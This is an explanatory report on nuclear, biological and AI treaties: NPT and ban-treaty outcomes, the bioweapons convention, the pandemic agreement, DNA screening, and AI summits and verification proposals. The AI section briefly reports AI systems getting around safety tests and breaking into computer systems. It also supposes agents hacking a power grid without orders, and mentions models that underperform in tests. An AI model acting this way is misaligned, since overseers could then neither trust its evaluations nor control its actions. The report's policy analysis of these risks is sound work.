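NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The 2022 conference failed over a Russian-occupied power station in Ukraine, and the 2015 conference over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. None of these disputes was about the ban treaty, which is the best answer to the claim that the ban would wreck the NPT.

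Agreement in May would have achieved little anyway. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The NPT's obligations remain in force without an agreed document, but the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

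The ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December with a declaration, which was easier to agree on because all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The parties urged those states to keep their weapons under human control as militaries adopt AI. They also set up a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations willing to help, but put off creating a trust fund.

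Parke said the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear-test veterans the week before, and France had just extended compensation for victims of its tests. The timing gives her claim some support, but British veterans had campaigned for decades and France has had a compensation law since 2010, so the conference may have affected when the governments acted more than whether they did.

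### Warheads since the ban

ICAN aims to abolish nuclear weapons, so it can reasonably be judged by how many there are and how ready they are for use. The figures below are estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Those for 2026 come from *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of SIPRI's annual survey, and the others come from its earlier surveys.

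| World total | January 2021 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads | 13,080 | 12,241 | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles | 9,620 | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 3,825 | 3,912 | 4,012 |
| On high alert | About 2,000 | About 2,100 | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 7 per cent since the ban entered into force, but only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling warheads they retired long ago. SIPRI expects the total to start rising soon. The number that armed forces could use has grown slightly, and more of them are deployed.

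Russia accounted for 78 of the 100 warheads added to the deployed total in 2025, and China and India accounted for the rest, according to the national figures in LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026). New START was still formally in force that year, so its expiry cannot have caused the increase. Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads do not prove that it broke the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

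The campaign has not achieved its own aim. It did create a law that binds 75 countries and a programme that may help people made ill by nuclear tests. Neither would probably exist yet if governments and campaigners had waited for the nuclear powers. The build-up might have been faster without the ban, but the governments responsible cite one another's weapons to explain their decisions, and none has said that the treaty slowed the build-up.

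## Agreements on biological risk: the weapons convention and the pandemic agreement

Unlike the nuclear ban, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds nearly every country, including the five recognised nuclear powers, but nobody can check whether they obey it. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which covers outbreaks of any origin. No country has signed it because the text is unfinished. Together the two treaties cover much of the danger that Carrick Flynn's backers hoped to reduce by getting him elected to Congress.

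### A ban without inspectors

Parties to the convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also may not make weapons or equipment to deliver them. The ban depends largely on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

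Inspectors would find it hard to tell what a facility is for, because the same tank can brew a vaccine or a weapon. A government could also destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial within weeks. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can track uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make. The Soviet Union also refused to let inspectors in, and the United States, which had already given up its own biological weapons under Nixon, accepted a ban without verification. A party that suspects another can only complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

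The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s its leaders ordered a new weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

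Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Some Soviet officials had assumed all along that the Americans were cheating too, and the convention had no inspectors who could show them otherwise.

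### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss a determined cheat but might expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. US drug companies had lobbied against routine visits, while arms-control groups and some scientists wanted them.

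The American argument about cheats was reasonable, but inspections can deter cheats without reliably catching them. If one visit a year had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme, the chance of exposure within ten years would be about 65 per cent. That assumes inspectors would visit the right buildings, which the Soviet Union would have tried to prevent.

Verification was off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of working on biological weapons and asked the Security Council to investigate, the first time any party had used the convention's complaint procedure. Only China voted with Russia. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the accusations among the events that brought countries back to verification. Inspectors could have helped the United States and Ukraine, which had no trusted outsider to clear them.

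That year the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text of its report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates the progress because the passages on verification mostly list what later discussions might cover, so adopting them would only start another negotiation about inspections. The report would also propose two new bodies, one to follow developments in science and the other to help countries use biology peacefully.

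The remaining disputes are old. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between countries that want easier access to biological materials and know-how and countries that want to keep the right to refuse exports. The group has five working days left, all in December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. The convention has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), and any of them can block a decision. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

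Few members of the public follow these negotiations. Specialist groups explain the science to delegations, many of which have very few staff, much as ICAN did for small countries during the talks on the nuclear ban. Their influence is hard to trace because much of the bargaining takes place in small private meetings.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Under the Pandemic Agreement, countries have duties to prevent outbreaks, watch for new diseases and strengthen their health systems. GHTC (2025), a briefing from a coalition that promotes health research, notes that governments' resources and domestic laws limit these duties. The United States and the European Union wanted strict duties to monitor disease. African governments objected to the cost, and the final text did not fully meet poorer countries' request for money to pay for the monitoring.

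The central bargain is in Article 12. A country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, which companies would use to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. If a pandemic follows, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to about 20 per cent of what it produces, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that and sell the rest to WHO at an affordable price.

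Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. If the pandemic agreement had applied then, WHO's 20% share would have been about 2.2 billion. COVAX, the programme that supplied poorer countries, had delivered only about 1 billion by mid-January 2022. The timing would have mattered as much as the total, because rich countries had bought most of the early doses.

A smaller version of the bargain already exists for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system in which countries share flu viruses and manufacturers promise vaccines and money in return. Indonesia's refusal was dangerous, but it probably got poorer countries a deal that years of appeals had failed to get.

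### The unfinished annex

Countries adopted the agreement without settling how the exchange would work, which they left to an annex. Wealthier countries mostly want a database that any scientist can use immediately. David Reddy, who heads the drug industry's international federation, points out in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that open sharing worked very well in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genome and vaccine developers could start at once. Many poorer countries want users to register and sign contracts first, because they doubt that companies will share anything once they have the data.

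A delay of a few weeks in designing a vaccine could lead to many deaths worldwide. But a government that expects nothing in return has less reason to report an outbreak quickly, and a database can't help with a virus whose data nobody has uploaded. The African Group has proposed that countries or regions keep control of their own samples and data. A manufacturer would then need one agreement with the country or region for access and another with WHO on sharing the benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

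The annex was due in May 2026, but nine rounds of talks had failed to produce it by 13 November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex, so it has none of the 60 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

The United States will not be among the first 60 under its current government. President Trump ordered the country to leave WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. It removed from the talks a country that had been the strongest advocate of disease monitoring and is home to many of the largest vaccine makers. American companies might still sign contracts with WHO, depending on how the annex defines a participating manufacturer.

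### What supporters and opponents changed

Third World Network, a development non-profit, and other health groups wanted firm obligations to share vaccines, and got part of what they wanted. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), published by the Geneva Graduate Institute, calls the fixed percentage of production one of developing countries' main requests. Those countries' governments had bitter memories of covid-19 and would very likely have asked for it without the groups' advocacy.

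The same groups did worse on technology transfer, meaning help for factories in other countries to make the same products. Negotiators worked for more than 24 hours without a break to resolve this last dispute. According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, the final wording leaves governments a lot of discretion because some rich countries were protecting their drug companies. Countries keep their existing rights to override patents.

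Opponents saw the pandemic agreement as a threat to national sovereignty. In Britain, more than 156,000 people signed a petition against joining any pandemic treaty without a referendum. MPs debated the petition in April 2023, and the government refused to hold a referendum. In May 2024, all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden not to support the agreement and said he would need the Senate's consent to join. Their votes alone could have blocked American ratification, so it was improbable even before Trump returned to office.

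These campaigns probably led to one change in the text. Drafts from late 2023 onwards stated that WHO could not order lockdowns or vaccinations, and Article 22 of the final version keeps that language. WHO would not have had that power even without the clause, so negotiators gave up nothing by adding it.

The campaigns' influence on governments is harder to judge. Slovakia, whose prime minister criticizes covid-19 vaccines, forced a vote in committee. No country voted against the agreement, but 11 abstained, including Italy, which cited sovereignty. Trump first tried to withdraw the United States from WHO in 2020, before the treaty talks began, so the campaigns cannot have given him the idea.

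*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, quotes many of the relevant clauses accurately. The table compares opponents' common claims with the agreement's text.

| Claim | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| WHO could order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination | Article 22 says WHO has no authority to do either |
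| WHO could take a fifth of a country's vaccines | The 20 per cent is a target for manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO |
| Countries would have to give away vaccine technology | Governments keep wide discretion |
| A country could join without a vote in its parliament | True in some countries, including Canada, where the cabinet decides |

The last claim is the strongest, though it is a complaint about national constitutions and applies equally to other treaties. WHO's head would also gain some power over companies with contracts, because their duty to supply vaccines begins when he declares a pandemic emergency. That power is far more limited than the power to close schools.

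### Whether treaties change what governments do

Even if 60 countries ratify the Pandemic Agreement, they may not act differently. The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies measuring the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 of these studies reported enough detail for them to combine the results.

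The researchers found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but they found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments gain diplomatic credit for signing and face no penalty for breaking their promises.

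Enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by many countries also seemed to do less than those negotiated by a few, perhaps because each extra country weakens the text.

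Both biological treaties look weak by these standards, because each involves nearly every country and neither penalizes governments that break it. The Pandemic Agreement's contracts with manufacturers would be legally binding, which makes them the closest it comes to enforcement. During the pandemic talks, Hoffman argued that countries should insist on enforcement if they want a treaty to matter. Countries that object to outside control are unlikely to agree.

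There are good reasons not to conclude that these treaties are useless. Countries choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members before a treaty has any effect. A treaty will look more effective than it is if the countries that join meant to comply anyway, and less effective than it is if bad governments join for show. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this is a serious problem for researchers but argue that a treaty can attract willing countries and still hold them to their promises later.

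The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case adding penalties to another treaty would achieve less than the average suggests.

Combining such different studies also loses information. Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero compared with its margin of error. A huge study of a tiny effect can score higher than a small study of a large effect, so the combined figures do not show how much any treaty changed. The effects of trade treaties are also easier to measure than those of weapons treaties, because trade is well recorded and nobody records the weapons programmes that governments decide not to start.

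Security treaties are especially difficult to study. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 13 statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that reached conflicting results, and raises the possibility that statistics can't determine the treaty's effect. The Biological Weapons Convention is just as hard to study, because so few countries remain outside it to serve as a comparison. The lack of proof that it works is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't. The Soviet biological weapons programme proves that the convention can fail, but doesn't show how often it does.

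The treaties' measured effects were largest around the time of signing, smaller after ratification and absent once a treaty entered into force. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the negotiations may have more effect than the law because they bring officials, journalists and civil society together. Alternatively, governments may change their policies first so that they can sign.

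### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a successful treaty, although environmental agreements did poorly on average. It limited CFCs, the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Within a decade, CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

The treaty gave governments and companies reasons to comply. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for replacements. Rabe (2026) also stresses that the industry was divided, as some large companies, including American ones, were already patenting substitutes and stood to gain if the old products disappeared. Only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's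 *An International Climate Success Story*.

Cheating could also be detected from a distance. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

Agreements on biological risk have few of these advantages. A few companies made most CFCs, but thousands of laboratories could grow a dangerous microbe, and air samples taken in another country cannot show what is in their freezers. Scientists cannot always replace a lethal virus with a harmless one and still learn the same things. Trade sanctions would be awkward because withholding goods such as medicines and laboratory supplies could help a disease spread. The Pandemic Agreement does provide for a financing mechanism, but the resolution adopting the agreement left the mechanism's terms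 for later talks (WHO, 2025).

Drug companies also have mixed interests, because they gain from quick access to samples but not from giving away a tenth of their vaccines. If the annex offered them faster or more reliable access than they could get alone, they might have a commercial reason to support it, as some chemical companies had for supporting the Montreal Protocol.

### Screening orders for DNA

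Governments can reduce some biological risks without waiting for a treaty. Companies sell made-to-order DNA by post, and in 2017 Canadian scientists disclosed that they had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces that cost about $100,000. A company can guard against misuse by comparing each order with the genes of known pathogens and checking the customer's identity before shipping anything suspicious. Many of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009.

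Voluntary screening of DNA orders can let dangerous sequences through. With the FBI's approval, researchers in Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Screening also adds costs that less careful suppliers avoid, which is a reason for governments to set a common rule.

In 2024 the Biden administration required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Foreign companies that wanted those customers would have had to follow the same standard. The rule resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, but one large buyer could impose it alone. A later president can also easily undo a rule made this way. In his May 2025 order on gain-of-function research, Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening rules, and they missed the deadline.

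A law would last longer. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for American suppliers, but it did not pass during that Congress. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. For a citizen worried about engineered pandemics, a national screening law is a more practical request than a new inspection treaty, because a single legislature can pass it and inspectors can place fake orders to test whether companies comply.

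Screening DNA orders might stop a small group that has to buy its DNA, but it can't replace the convention, because a government with its own laboratories, as the Soviet Union had, would not need to order any.

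## International agreements on advanced AI since 2023

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a company or country may build. Most of what governments have agreed about AI since 2023 is voluntary, and the United States and China, which lead in the technology, have not joined the two most demanding declarations. The agreements have still produced government testing institutes and shared research, and in autumn 2026 a group of mostly smaller countries began asking for agreements that go much further.

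### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious or catastrophic harm. The declaration contained no specific commitments, but some practical work followed. Nearly 30 governments agreed to create a scientific network that would follow the technology, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and Yoshua Bengio led an international report on the evidence about AI's dangers.

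At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to state in advance what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Many of them published plans for doing this, but nobody could enforce the promise, and no official body had the power to decide whether a company had broken it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it had kept its commitments.

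By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments cared more about growth. The summit's statement was mostly about economic opportunity, and Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, thought it did almost nothing for safety. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed it, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (CNW, 2025). The United States refused to sign and warned against excessive regulation. Britain also refused, because it found the text too vague about global governance. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, note that both countries then dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing institutes.

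The New Delhi summit of February 2026 regained the support of the United States with a declaration that committed countries to very little. According to cesiafr's French commentary *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, the declaration uses the word "voluntary" 15 times.

The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the European Union and the Biden administration signed it on the first day. Parties must ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence and sets no limit on what developers may build, so it would do little about loss of control over AI even if every signatory ratified it.

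The United Nations has concentrated on establishing the facts about AI. An advisory body of 39 experts from 33 countries worked from 2023 to 2024, according to UNRIC's *Committing to the responsible use of artificial intelligence in the international sphere*. The General Assembly then adopted a compact in 2024 that started the process of creating a permanent scientific panel (Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*). The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in early 2026 over American objections. The panel reviews evidence about civilian AI and cannot make rules.

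### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian and Finnish governments and their allies published a short statement, whose full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It notes that AI systems had recently got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems, and it makes three requests:

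1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

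Press reports differ on how many countries signed. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives 20, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, and others give 22. The Finnish president's page lists 22 people, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so 20 countries had signed by that day: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

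The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain wanted international cooperation but feared that signing would alienate the White House, according to Mitk (2026), an Armenian news site. Britain risked losing access to new AI models, which its AI Security Institute depends on. The White House had just told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with British testers until American testers had cleared them.

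The Call's wording is weaker than its title. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing without saying who would compel them, and asks governments only to "explore" a new institution. The signatories could still act on much of it alone. The European Union already requires developers that sell the most capable models there to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and other governments could set similar conditions for their own markets. But they could not verify what happens inside an American or Chinese data centre without permission.

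Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has also discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. The obvious model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis and Carney later chaired. Its standards are not binding, but most large economies write them into national law because foreign banks might otherwise refuse to deal with domestic ones. AI companies do not depend on one another's good standing in the same way.

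### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Later that week he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times, in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), reported that the next exchange was due by November and took this to mean the leaders' meeting that month.

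An incident channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without anyone's orders, Beijing might think the United States had attacked it, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

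Neither the United States nor China agreed to limit AI development. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said it must always remain under human control (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and estimated its lead over China at a year or more (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

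Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and nobody has publicly defined "major". Xi's published remarks were more general, calling for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeating that humans must stay in control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*,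 2026).

Trump's position had softened slightly. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and China objected. The limits slow China down without its consent, so they give it no reason to accept a common rule, although the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for inspections.

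### The Paris commitments of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron, who had not signed the September Call, held his own meeting on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The resulting "Paris Call" proposes that governments and companies build a common framework for testing models, especially for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive test results to a public repository, in a standard format. Developers promised to give qualified outsiders access to their models and to have a way to shut the models down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays after a large disaster.

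Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed an international declaration on AI safety and security, along with ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as a signatory. Japan did attend, but its prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

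Five of the six governments had already signed the September Call, so the Paris meeting's main achievement was getting promises from companies. Those promises are voluntary. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The Seoul promises support his view. The public repository is the easiest part to check, since anyone will be able to see whether it contains a company's results.

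### The Manchester Compact

10 Downing Street lists four guardrails for the "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

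Burnham hopes to secure agreement at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Those standards may matter more than the guardrails, which hardly any government would reject in principle. Governments would find it much harder to sign a compact specifying which tests a developer must run and what result should stop a release.

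In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026). The G20 works by consensus, so one member can block a text, but a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington the Trump administration had persuaded every member, including China, to endorse the non-binding Carolina Principles. Under these principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators for it (Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). G20 members Germany, Canada and Australia later signed a Call that proposes exploring a new international institution. They may see no conflict between the two texts, or they may not take either very seriously.

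British officials are considering a "coalition of the willing" that would start without the reluctant powers, according to Enikos (2026), a Greek site summarising Politico's reporting. Few people know what the compact would contain. Burnham was expected to begin with private talks and avoid a confrontation in Miami. A coalition without the United States and China would face the same difficulty as the countries that banned nuclear weapons, but it would have an advantage over them because American AI companies want to sell to its members, whereas makers of nuclear weapons sell almost entirely to their own governments.

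### What a treaty could limit

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the heads of OpenAI have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the specialised chip, which only a few factories can make.

Larger training runs are easier to detect. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time of the Bletchley summit, performs about 10^15 operations a second, and developers can use perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. Completing 10^26 operations, California's threshold for frontier models, in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips and roughly 40 megawatts of power. Satellite images and electricity records would reveal a site of that size. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period would take about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building.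 Newer chips are faster and more energy-efficient, so both sites would now be smaller.

| What the treaty limits | How inspectors would check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Track chips from the factory to registered data centres | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the treaty |
| Size of training runs | Compare records from the chips with the run the developer declared | Small runs, and gains from better methods |
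| Dangerous capabilities | Test each model | Models that nobody declares, or that perform worse in tests than in use |

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published one of the strictest drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Members would also have to put any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, under monitoring. The limits are this low because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every six months, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over three years. A fixed limit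 would soon stop working unless the treaty let someone lower it.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could check the size of a training run without watching it. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the copies saved by a random sample of chips matched the record. If a developer secretly used 1 per cent of its chips for a banned run, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

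That works only on chips the inspectors know about, and chipmakers would have to build in a secure way to save the copies. Inspectors would struggle most with secret sites and with work spread thinly over many small ones. They could also miss improvements to a finished model, or a model that a thief has copied onto a drive. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to cover some of these gaps, as they did for the Soviet germ-weapons programme, though that took almost two decades.

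### How verification can turn a race into an agreement

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The first number in each pair is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise alone does not help, because each still gains by breaking it.

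Now suppose inspectors detect secret racing with probability d, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that cheats undetected gets 4, and one that is caught gets 1. The expected value of cheating is 4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 a country gets by keeping the agreement if d is greater than 1/3. Inspectors who would catch cheating only half the time could therefore keep the agreement stable.

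How likely detection must be to deter cheating depends heavily on how much leaders value winning. "Whoever wins SI wins", Trump said after Shenzhen. If winning alone is worth 10 instead of 4, a leader gains by cheating unless the chance of detection exceeds 7/9, or about 78 per cent. A leader who believes that nobody can control superintelligence would value winning alone at less than 3. That leader has no reason to cheat and needs inspections only to be sure that the other side shares this belief. Persuading governments of the danger can therefore reduce the need for verification.

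The example leaves out false alarms, which could restart the race when nobody had cheated. It also leaves out other countries. If a third country could build the same systems, it would have to join too, or the first two would lose their reason to hold back.

### The case for a treaty and the case against it

The argument for a treaty is that companies and governments may be unable to stop alone even if they want to, because a developer that pauses can lose its customers and a country can lose its lead. A shared limit removes that disadvantage and gives researchers time to find out whether they can control more capable systems. If AI comes close to improving itself without human help, as Burnham fears, governments may have little time to negotiate after the danger becomes obvious.

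Critics expect some countries to cheat on a treaty, which would then hold back only those that obey it. The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention gives them good reason. Supporters can answer that training a frontier model leaves far more traces than making biological weapons in a fermentation tank, and that New START's inspections worked for about a decade between countries that did not trust each other. This answer works for large data centres but gets weaker as developers need fewer chips to train such models.

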